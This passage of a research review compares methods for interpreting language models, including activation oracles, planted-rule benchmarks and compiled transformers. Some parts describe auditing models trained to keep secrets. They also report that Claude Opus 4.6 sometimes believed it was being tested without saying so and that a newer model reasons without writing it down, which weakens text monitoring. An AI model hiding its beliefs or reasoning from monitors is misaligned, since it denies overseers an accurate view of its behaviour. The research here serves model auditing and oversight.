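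Patchscopes scored worst even though it had the most attempts. Li and colleagues inserted each activation at every layer of the verbaliser in turn, which gave 32 answers for Llama, and counted the question as correct if any answer was right. The method was also unstable, as its average for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when they ran the same jobs one after another instead of in parallel.

LIT's answers also depend on the wording of the question. In the coin example, LIT answered "the fifty-cent coin" to a question about the "official currency" and "the New Zealand dollar" to one about the "monetary unit". When the question included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, LIT's answer was consistent with that claim.

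### Rebuilding the input from the activations

A verbaliser doesn't receive the input text, so it could match the baseline only if the activations preserve enough of that text. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues trained a separate inversion model on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its activations at layer 15, then applied it to the six tasks.

With the activations of all tokens, the reconstruction was almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts. With a single activation, the best BLEU score was 13, but the reconstruction usually kept the structure and topic of the original. For example, a phrase about a team moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

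Li and colleagues then gave the rebuilt texts and the questions to an ordinary Llama model, without any activations. With texts rebuilt from all tokens, its average accuracy over the six tasks was 0.64, the same as LIT's. With texts rebuilt from one activation, it averaged 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes with 32 attempts.

The experiment shows that a verbaliser could answer most of these questions by recovering the input text and answering from it, but not that LIT or Patchscopes work this way. To find out, researchers need questions whose answers can't be inferred from the input.

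### When the target and the verbaliser know different things

Li and colleagues wrote such questions about 72 fictional people, each with six attributes, including a country and a favourite food. They fine-tuned a target model on 500 biographies and interviews per person, in three versions.

- In the original version, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the same facts belong to different people, and Mohammad Aziz comes from France.
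- In the fantasy version, names and facts are both invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The target then read only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbaliser had to name the country or another attribute. On the original facts, LIT got 72% of the countries right and the input-only baseline 36%. On the shuffled facts, LIT got 3% and the baseline 2%. On the fantasy facts, every method scored zero on every attribute, although the target could complete sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute.

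LIT's answers for the shuffled target are more revealing than its low score. Li and colleagues compared these answers with the facts the target had learned and with the original facts, which the target had never been trained on.

| Attribute | Match with the facts the target learned | Match with the original facts |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.03 |
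| Music genre | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.01 | 0.42 |

LIT was evidently guessing from the names. Patchscopes did better than the baseline on the shuffled sports (0.24) and board games (0.27). But an ordinary Llama model with 32 attempts and no activations reached 0.19 on both, so most of that success probably came from the number of attempts.

Li and colleagues conclude that the verbaliser relied on its own knowledge, but the table alone doesn't quite establish this. The target and the verbaliser both come from Llama 3.1, which presumably already associated the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan. LIT may have read this association from the target's activations but missed the newer fact.

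Another of their experiments rules this out for a different set of facts. They fine-tuned the verbaliser on fantasy facts and used as the target an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Lucky guesses may explain part of these scores, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even a guess had to use words that only the verbaliser had learned.

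The zero scores on the fantasy facts are harder to interpret. A verbaliser that was never trained on the word "Veloria" is unlikely to write it, however well it reads activations. The facts may also have been hard to read from the target's activations for "My name is", even if they were in its weights. In the version with ten values per attribute, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the target's activations and tested them on other people the target had learned about. The probes averaged 0.25, compared with about 0.10 for random guessing.

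### Information that is missing from the input

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to show that better training lets a verbaliser report what a target model has learned. They trained each verbaliser only on activations from an ordinary chat model, then applied it to fine-tuned copies of that model.

They built their own shuffled set of 100 fictional people. For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training mix. Guessing would also give about 5%, since often only three to five people share a value. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. The oracles had learned neither the names nor the facts, and the shuffled facts don't fit the names, so the improvement is evidence that the oracles read something from the target. The improvement is small for the open models, perhaps because of the targets, which answered over 80% of open questions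 about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

Other tests used models trained to keep a secret. In Taboo, a model gives hints about a word, such as "moon", that it must never say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the model follows an encoded instruction that it must not reveal. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method.

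These secrets are absent from the readable input, but they can still be extracted without access to the model's internals. The best method for doing so was to write the beginning of a message, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it. The oracles matched or beat this method on two of the three secret-keeping tests and did worse on the third.

Karvonen and colleagues also removed much of the input's influence by running the original model and a fine-tuned version on the same prompt and giving the oracle the difference between their activations. Since both models read the same text, the difference mainly reflects the fine-tuning. For models trained on bad advice in one domain, such as risky financial advice, an auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions could typically name the domain. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method designed for such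 differences and slightly better than without access to the model's internals.

### A benchmark designed with inversion in mind

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) introduces AObench, a set of eleven tests meant to be hard to pass by reconstructing the text. In one, the oracle has to predict whether the target is about to revise its reasoning. In another, it predicts which multiple-choice answer the target would give if interrupted mid-reasoning. Other tests check whether the oracle's descriptions are specific and whether they contain invented details.

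They also changed the training. A language model split the target's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second part, which had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Together with activations from more layers and other changes, this raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

Bauer and colleagues find it especially promising to take activations from identical tokens in different contexts and check whether the oracle's answers differ. An oracle that only recovers those tokens would fail this test. But a transformer's activations also carry information about earlier text, so an oracle could pass by recovering the context. The test therefore rules out only the simplest kind of inversion.

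Bauer and colleagues compared the oracle with a reader of the text on one task, explaining why the target was about to revise its reasoning. With activations from the last 50 tokens, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than the target's base model scored with the full text and the same question. However, the base model had no special training. When they trained a model on the oracle's tasks with all the preceding text instead of activations, it performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote and say they are too uncertain to present it as strong evidence, but it is the most relevant control in the paper, and a full comparison on all eleven tests would be valuable.

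The oracle could still be useful if it only tied with the control. The control is a copy of the target and computes similar activations when it reads the text, so it may use the same information. Bauer and colleagues add that an oracle could show whether one specific activation contains some information, or help audit a different model, such as a fine-tuned one. But a tie would mean that the oracle adds little to monitoring a model whose text is available.

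### Blind spots and confident errors

A verbaliser can also miss information that the activations contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words. They then trained a separate oracle on each model's activations, expecting it to specialise in that model. The table shows how often oracles named the exact secret word for models trained only on Taboo data to give helpful hints.

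| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| The original model, without a secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

The 94% is also a good result for ordinary oracles. It is the average accuracy over five kinds of prompt, including off-topic requests, where the text contains no clue to the word. Even if the oracle was right every time on the other four kinds, it needed 70% accuracy on the off-topic requests to reach this average.

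The drop to 35% is specific to the word. For a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Probes could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, and the word became more likely again when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the fine-tuning from the oracle's middle layers. The oracle had probably learned to ignore a signal that was always present in training but was never the right answer. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, and the study covers only one base model. Still, if an oracle doesn't reveal a secret, an auditor can't conclude that the target has none.

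An auditor also can't rely on an oracle's stated confidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles, which named secret words correctly in 17% to 65% of cases. The confidence the oracles reported, on a scale from 0 to 100, was not useful for telling whether they were right. Agreement among twenty sampled answers was a much better indicator. In one example, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while 75% of the samples agreed on the right answer and only 10% on the wrong one. But agreement doesn't identify the source of an answer, since a verbaliser that always guesses Pakistan from the name would give the same answer every time.

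A newer kind of verbaliser learns without question-and-answer data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description that mostly restates the input might also score well, because activations preserve so much of the input. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods.

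In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that monitors that inspect a model's activations directly are becoming more urgent. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so there is less to find by monitoring the text.

### Telling the target, the verbaliser and the input apart

An input-only baseline can show that a test is too easy, but beating the baseline doesn't prove that a verbaliser read its answers from the activations. With Ministral on the original facts about fictional people, LIT got every country right and the baseline got 3% right, mostly because the baseline refused or gave long-winded replies. On the shuffled facts, LIT got 1% of countries right. A fair baseline needs the same training and answer format as the verbaliser.

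A stronger design keeps the input and the verbaliser fixed and swaps the target, as in the model swaps in the first section. The two targets have learned different facts about the same names, and the verbaliser's answers for each target are scored against both sets of facts. A verbaliser that ignores the target gives the same answers both times, so its average match with the right target's facts equals its average match with the wrong target's. If the verbaliser uses any information from the target, the first average should be higher. Li and colleagues' results for LIT with Llama allow this comparison. These are the figures for countries.

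| Target trained on | Match with original facts | Match with shuffled facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The average match is (0.72 + 0.03)/2 ≈ 0.38 with the right target's facts and (0.94 + 0.03)/2 ≈ 0.49 with the wrong target's, so there is no sign that LIT read the countries the targets had learned. Food is the only one of the six attributes where the match is higher with the right facts, at 0.11 compared with 0.09.

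Researchers can also keep the input and the target fixed and change what the verbaliser knows. Its answers should then stay the same, and it should never report facts that it has learned but the target has not. Using a verbaliser from another model family would make this test more demanding, but current methods hardly work across families. When Ministral read Llama's activations, LIT scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six fact-retrieval tasks.

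Both designs need a check, for example with a probe, that the activations contain the information. Otherwise, the verbaliser may fail because the information is missing from the target's activations, not because it cannot read them. Even an answer that matches the target after every swap may not be privileged, because prompting each target directly might reveal the same fact. Pando, a benchmark described in the next section, controls what prompting can reveal.

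## Tests on models with a planted rule

Benchmark designers can score explanations properly if they know what the model relies on, and one way to know is to choose the rule themselves. Researchers have done this by changing a dataset so that a model can do well only by using a certain feature, by setting a network's weights by hand, and by fine-tuning language models to follow a rule. Each approach guarantees something different about the model.

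### Making a watermark necessary

Even when a planted pattern predicts the label perfectly, a model can use another feature instead, as with the triangle inside the house. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found the same problem in an earlier benchmark with pictures of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the animal. The benchmark's designers had shown that a network could classify the pictures from the background alone, and they used the background as the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on these pictures and found that it was accurate when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal.

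They solve this by limiting how accurate a model can be using only the original image. In a dataset with two equally common classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original image then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% for r = 0.5. Next, they add a watermark to every image whose new label is 1. A model that reliably exceeds the limit must be using the watermark.

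The same procedure would show which feature the model uses in the four-feature example. If we replace the labels with coin flips and set x₁ to the new label, x₂ still equals the old label, which doesn't help predict the new one. Any model that reliably beats 50% accuracy then has to use x₁.

A model can also beat the limit by luck, but it is very unlikely to beat it by much. The experiments below use 200 test images for each pair of classes. On that many images, a model that guesses has about a 0.3% chance of reaching 60% accuracy and less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of reaching 95%.

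The guarantee doesn't show which part of the watermark the model uses. The watermark consists of the letters "IMG" and four random digits, somewhere inside a fixed rectangle. A network might recognise only the letters, and in an unmarked image it might use the fact that the rectangle is empty. Zhou and colleagues therefore take the whole rectangle as the reference in every image, with or without a watermark. Their score is the share of attribution inside it:

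Σ |e_i| over the rectangle / Σ |e_i| over the whole image.

If the network uses the letters and ignores the digits, an explanation that highlights only the letters should get a full score, but one that highlights only the digits gets a full score too.

A model can predict a planted rule's labels with high accuracy and still use other features. Suppose a network's output is 10w + b, where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and b lies between −1 and 1 depending on the rest of the picture. The sign of the output is always right, but a faithful explainer would still attribute part of the output to the rest of the picture.

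### Saliency maps, attention and rationales

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on randomly labelled images of two similar bird species. The images of class 1 contained one of five artefacts: a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and the researchers used five methods to explain those networks.

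No method consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would average 40%. Some attribution outside the region may be correct, as in the example with 10w + b, but learning about birds would do little to help a network predict random labels. The methods often marked a watermark better than the place where one was missing. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although explainers are most needed for artefacts that people would overlook.

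The results for r above 0.5 are harder to interpret, because the bird is then also informative and the correct split of credit is unknown. As a guide, Zhou and colleagues use a Shapley value, which gives the artefact at least 1.5 − r of the credit in a perfectly accurate model. Many maps fell outside this range. But the value measures what each part of the image reveals about the label, much like the conditional Shapley values discussed earlier. At r = 1, a map of a network that looks only at the bird would still have to give the watermark half of the credit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is somewhat counterintuitive, and their results for r = 0.5 don't depend on it.

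They also planted a rule in beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. They then trained a language model with an attention layer, which assigns the words weights that add up to 1. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review depended on the label. These received 12.0% of the attention, while the uninformative articles in the first half received 12.6%.

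This is good evidence against reading attention weights as a measure of each word's importance, but it doesn't show that the weights misdescribe the model's internal steps. The model computes a vector for each position from the whole review before the attention layer, so the vector at "beer" may carry information about the "the" in front of it.

Rationale models, which select some words and then predict from those words alone, did much better. When Zhou and colleagues allowed two such models to select between 7% and 15% of the words, they chose almost exactly the articles, except that one model, at the lowest rate, tended to select the first few words of each review. When some articles were uninformative, the models still selected almost only articles, but they included uninformative ones and missed informative ones, especially the model trained by reinforcement learning.

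Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, gave film reviews random labels and planted text in them in three ways. They added one word (such as "excellent" or "terrible"), added a short sentence, or replaced 27% of the words on average. The replacements depended on the label and included choices between "he" and "she", "in" and "on", and commas and full stops. The table shows the share of planted words that an explainer ranked at the top.

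| Explainer | One word added | Sentence added | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Removing one word at a time | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Random order | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Zhou and Shah conclude that the explainers perform poorly on everything except single words. But a model can get the label from the punctuation alone, so the lower scores may partly come from errors in the reference answer. The random labels prove that the model uses some of the planted words, but it may not use all of them.

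Another advantage of planted words is that an explainer can't optimise its score directly, because only the researchers know which words they planted. An explainer can directly optimise scores based on removing words and measuring the change in output. Zhou and Shah wrote an explainer that searches for the ranking with the best score, and it beat LIME by 0.720 to 0.649 on a combination of two such scores. However, tests with planted words cover only rules that researchers can plant.

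### The same pictures, two networks

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) presents BAM, a benchmark that avoids the question of how much attribution is correct. Yang and Kim paste objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten other classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They train one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The table shows each network's accuracy when part of the picture is removed. Chance accuracy is 10%.

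| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The object matters more for the object network than for the scene network, so an explainer's score is the average attribution it gives the object's pixels for the object network minus the average for the scene network. An edge detector would score about 0 because it returns the same map for both. Grad-CAM scored highest among the saliency methods. TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept defined by example pictures, scored slightly higher. The comparison tests whether an explainer detects a large difference between two networks, not whether either map is accurate.

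A finer version of the test is less convincing. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks, with dogs in one scene class for the first network, in two for the second, and so on. They expected the dog to matter less with each step, and checked this by removing it from pictures of bamboo forests, a class that contained dogs for all ten networks. The loss of accuracy was 14 to 21 points for the first six networks and close to zero for the other four. The test therefore separates two groups of networks more clearly than it ranks all ten. Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed across the ten networks, so it fails whether the test is treated as a ranking or as a comparison of two groups.

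Zhou and colleagues object that a scene network could rely on the scene alone even when a dog predicts the class. They also suspect that removing the dog lowers accuracy because the pictures become unfamiliar. The second objection is weak for the first few networks in this series, which were trained on many scenes without dogs.

### A network that counts colours

After training a network that did not use the central objects, Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a convolutional network by hand so that it outputs the most common colour in an image. Each image has four patches in different colours on a dark grey background.

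The network first has to recognise colours, which are triples of whole numbers from 0 to 255. For a whole number x, the function

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

is 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. With i = 4, for example, x = 7 gives 3 − 2 = 1 and x = 4 gives 0. A second step,

I_N(x) = ReLU( I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x) ),

is 1 only if x is exactly N. To detect the orange with red, green and blue values of 255, 127 and 0, the network computes

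C = ReLU( I_255(r) + I_127(g) + I_0(b) − 2 ).

C is 1 if all three values match. If only two match, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. Further layers add up C over the whole image to count the pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities.

This design determines the reference answer, in which pixels of the winning colour count as 1, pixels of the other three colours as −1 and background pixels as 0. Zhang and colleagues also added optional channels with random connections, which disturb the count if a pixel has neither a patch colour nor the background colour. This imitates the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on inputs unlike their training data.

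An explainer passed if its F1 score, adapted to continuous attributions, was at least 0.5. Grad-CAM passed for the winning colour, the only part of the answer it is designed to find. LIME, which treats groups of pixels as single features, passed with two ways of grouping the pixels and failed with a third. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background, a grey of (20, 20, 20) that is hard to tell from black.

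The failure with black may be due more to the choice of baseline than to integrated gradients. Black is not one of this network's usual input colours, so changing a background pixel from black to grey does change the count, and attribution to the background can be correct for that comparison. DeepSHAP also used a black baseline, which may explain some of its wrong signs. In a second hand-built network, which counts white pixels on black and returns the remainder after division by 30, both methods had nearly perfect precision and recall.

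The reference also fits the pixel counts better than the probabilities. If a colour is 100 pixels behind the winner, one more pixel of it barely changes the winner's probability, yet the reference gives that pixel the same weight as a pixel of a colour in close second place. Zhang and colleagues measured some attributions after the softmax, where equal weights are inaccurate.

They then used the network to check three tests that change pixels and measure the effect on the output. Insertion adds pixels to a black canvas in order of attribution, and Deletion blackens the image's pixels in the same order. Sensitivity-N blackens random groups of pixels and compares the change in output with the group's total attribution. The table shows how well each test's ranking of eight explainers correlates with the ranking by the reference answer.

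| Test | With the reaction to unfamiliar colours | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three correlations are lower when the network reacts to unfamiliar colours. The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only eight explainers, but the drop is consistent with the results for the white-pixel network. In that network, blackened pixels look like the background, and adapted versions of the tests had correlations between 0.94 and 1.00.

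Zhang and colleagues accept that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. For example, I_N has a sharp peak at N, the value it detects, so its gradient is undefined there. The result of a gradient method at that point depends partly on a convention in the software. A method that fails on this network might therefore still work on ordinary ones.

### Decision trees in a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to plant rules in it. In one scenario, the model reads a description of a car and recommends whether to buy it. The description has ten fields: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. The other scenarios concern choosing films and judging whether a request violates a policy.

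Each rule is a decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth 1 applies one test, such as whether the car is used, and outputs yes or no. A tree of depth 2 might test the condition and then the price, with different price limits for new and used cars. A tree of depth d uses d of the ten fields and can contain 2^d − 1 different tests.

Some of the models learned only to answer, some to add a true reason, such as "yes, because condition = Used", and some to add a false reason taken from a second tree that uses entirely different fields. Varying the explanation controls what prompting can reveal, which most tests of verbalisers don't do. There are 720 models in total, 20 for each combination of depth, scenario and kind of explanation.

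The test gives GPT-5.1 ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one interpretability tool for those inputs. GPT-5.1 writes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 other inputs. The score is the percentage of those 90 inputs on which the rule gives the same answer as the model.

The tools include the gradient and RelP, a variant that changes how the signal passes backwards through the network. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to earlier layers, to show which words already score highest there. Circuit tracing draws a graph of internal features and their effects on one another and on the answer. In the last row, a program that uses none of these tools tries 200,000 decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote among them.

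| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents, ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Nothing (tree-searching program) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

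When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the gradient and RelP added 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points, which Zhong and colleagues round to 3 to 5. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 points, so the interval for the gradient overlaps the one for the ten answers alone. However, every method explained the same models with the same ten inputs, so the differences between methods are more precise than the separate intervals imply.

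### How much internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any tool can contribute. Let D be the ten inputs and answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to X. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(I/2),

where I = I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information about the answer that the tool adds to everything else. The best predictor always gives the more probable answer. A tool can therefore improve it only by changing the probability of "yes", and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability changes on average.

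If I = 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the limit is √0.0025 = 0.05, or five percentage points. For comparison, an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer contains 0.69 nats. So a small amount of information could be enough for gains like those in the table, although the formula gives only an upper limit. If the ten answers and the explanation already determine the model's decision, I is 0 and no tool can help the best predictor.

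GPT-5.1 isn't the best predictor, so a tool could help it even when I = 0, by pointing to a field that the ten answers already identify. For models with false explanations, the tree-searching program came within 0.2 points of RelP without any internal access. The program knew that the rule was a tree, which the prompt for GPT-5.1 didn't mention, but its result still suggests that part of the measured gain may come from GPT-5.1's imperfect use of the ten answers.

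The evidence that internal information helps is stronger when the task is only to name the right fields. For models without explanations, RelP reached an F1 of 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the tree-searching program and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 alone. At depth 4, RelP's F1 was 56.7% and GPT-5.1's alone was 34.0%, but their accuracies were only 60.8% and 57.2%. A tree of that depth can contain 15 questions, and knowing the fields isn't enough to know the thresholds.

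### Scores that follow the field and not the rule

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into an importance score for each of the five car fields that have two possible values, such as new or used. They then measured how much of the variance in these scores was explained by which field was being scored, how much more by the field's value, and how much more by whether the model's rule used the field. The table shows these shares for 80 models.

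| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SAE latents, ranked by how distinctive they are | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| SAE latents, ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

A score that depends only on the field is the same whether the model uses the car's condition or ignores it. The SAE latents in the fourth row came close to this. Their descriptions mentioned the car's condition 110 times on average when the rule ignored it and 123 times when the rule used it. They never mentioned colour. These tools mostly showed that the model was reading about a car, which is already clear from the input.

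The explanation doesn't cover every failure. The scores of the SAE latents ranked by gradient didn't depend on any of the three factors, and the analysis didn't include circuit tracing. The SAE scores also rely on automatic descriptions of latents, which may be wrong, and on SAEs trained before the models were fine-tuned. The results are therefore evidence against using existing SAEs in this way, but weaker evidence about SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models.

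Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method. The best of its 78 variants was 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP. This variant mainly combined RelP with better prompts and candidate rules, and the agent found no new kind of internal signal.

### The rule and the steps that compute it

Fine-tuning controls a model's answers on the inputs researchers test. Zhong and colleagues required each model to match its tree on more than 95% of 2,000 inputs. In a tree of depth 4, each of the 16 outcomes covers about 6% of inputs, so a model could be wrong on most of the inputs for one outcome and still meet this requirement. The accuracy scores account for such errors because they compare the extracted rule with the model's own answers.

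A bigger gap is that the planted rule doesn't specify the model's internal steps. Zhong and colleagues say they don't claim the models contain explicit decision trees. Suppose the rule is to buy a car if it is used and costs less than $20,000. A model could check whether the car is used first, check the price first, or add up evidence from both at once. All three give the same answers, so the training data can't determine which one the model learns.

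This limits the conclusions about the tools. The test covers which input fields matter and how, and gradient attributions are designed to show which ones matter. Circuit tracing is meant to describe the steps between input and output. Its output didn't help GPT-5.1 predict the models' answers, but the planted tree can't show whether it described those steps correctly. Checking that requires a model whose steps are known, such as the hand-built colour counter or a transformer compiled from a program.

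## Tests on transformers compiled from programs

To make a compiled transformer, researchers write a short program, and software converts it into weights without any training. Because they know the program's steps, they can score an explainer on how the model gets from input to output. When a language model is instead fine-tuned to follow a rule, researchers know the rule but not the steps the model uses to follow it.

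### A language that matches the layers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), the language for these programs. A RASP program takes a sequence and computes further sequences of the same length. For the input "cab", the built-in variables are `tokens` = [c, a, b] and `indices` = [0, 1, 2]. The language has two kinds of operation.

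- An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there. For example, 2 · `indices` gives [0, 2, 4]. It corresponds to a feed-forward layer (MLP), which processes each position separately.
- A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions. `select` marks the pairs of positions that satisfy a condition, and `aggregate` averages a variable over the marked positions. If a position selects the first and third of the values [4, 8, 6], it receives 5. This corresponds to an attention head, which takes a weighted average over positions.

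A program therefore gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads a transformer needs for the task. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes functions with short RASP programs as easy for transformers to represent.

### One program, layer by layer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues built the compiler in *Tracr* (2023). Tracr first makes a graph of the program's operations and lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head, using a library of hand-made parts. It then assigns the parts to layers, gives each variable its own dimensions in the activation vector, and writes out the weight matrices. Every layer reads from and adds to this activation vector, also called the residual stream, at each token.

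One of the paper's examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are an x. It has three lines.

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks the positions that hold an x.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks over the selected positions.

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the tokens, their positions and a constant 1), and `is_x` and `frac_prevs` have one each. For the input "xacx", the layers write the following:

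| Layer | Variable it writes | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | none | – | – | – | – |
| MLP 1 | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | none | – | – | – | – |

Attention 1 and MLP 2 do nothing, and are there only because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers. An explainer that gives Attention 1 a role is wrong about this network, even if its explanation sounds plausible.

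### Counting ones or counting zeros

Suppose we write two programs that report the more common symbol in a binary string of odd length. Program A marks the ones, averages the marks over the whole string and outputs 1 if the average is above 0.5. Program B marks the zeros and outputs 1 if the average is below 0.5. Both would fit into the same layers as the example above, with the comparison in MLP 2. For the string 10110, they compute the following:

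| Step | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Marks from MLP 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Average from Attention 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Output of MLP 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Output after setting all marks to 0 | 0 | 1 |

The strings have odd length, so ties are impossible and the programs agree on every string. No dataset can distinguish them, and a feature attribution should be the same for both. But "MLP 1 marks the ones" is true only of A. An explainer that returns this sentence for both networks is describing the task, as is one that says both networks find the majority. A researcher can tell the networks apart by overwriting the marks, as the last row of the table shows.

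A list of important parts leaves out how networks A and B differ. MLP 1, Attention 2 and MLP 2 matter in both, so a benchmark that scores only which parts matter has the same reference answer for each.

### A larger supply of programs

RASP programs are slow to write by hand, so Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to have language models write them. Their collection, *TracrBench*, contains 121 programs and the transformers compiled from them. One program replaces each element of a list with 0 or 1, depending on whether its position is even or odd. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, the longest uses 43, and the largest networks have 2.7 million parameters.

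A program had to compile, run without errors and pass Tracr's own validation. Both the program and its network also had to give the right output on 1,000 test inputs. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model tested, wrote correct programs for 57 of 101 tasks (56%) in up to five attempts each, compared with 96% of the tasks in Python. Current models would very likely do better. The researchers wrote the remaining programs.

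### Swapping internal values between inputs

Compiled weights look very different from trained ones because most are zero and each variable has its own dimensions. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train ordinary-looking networks to follow a program's internal steps.

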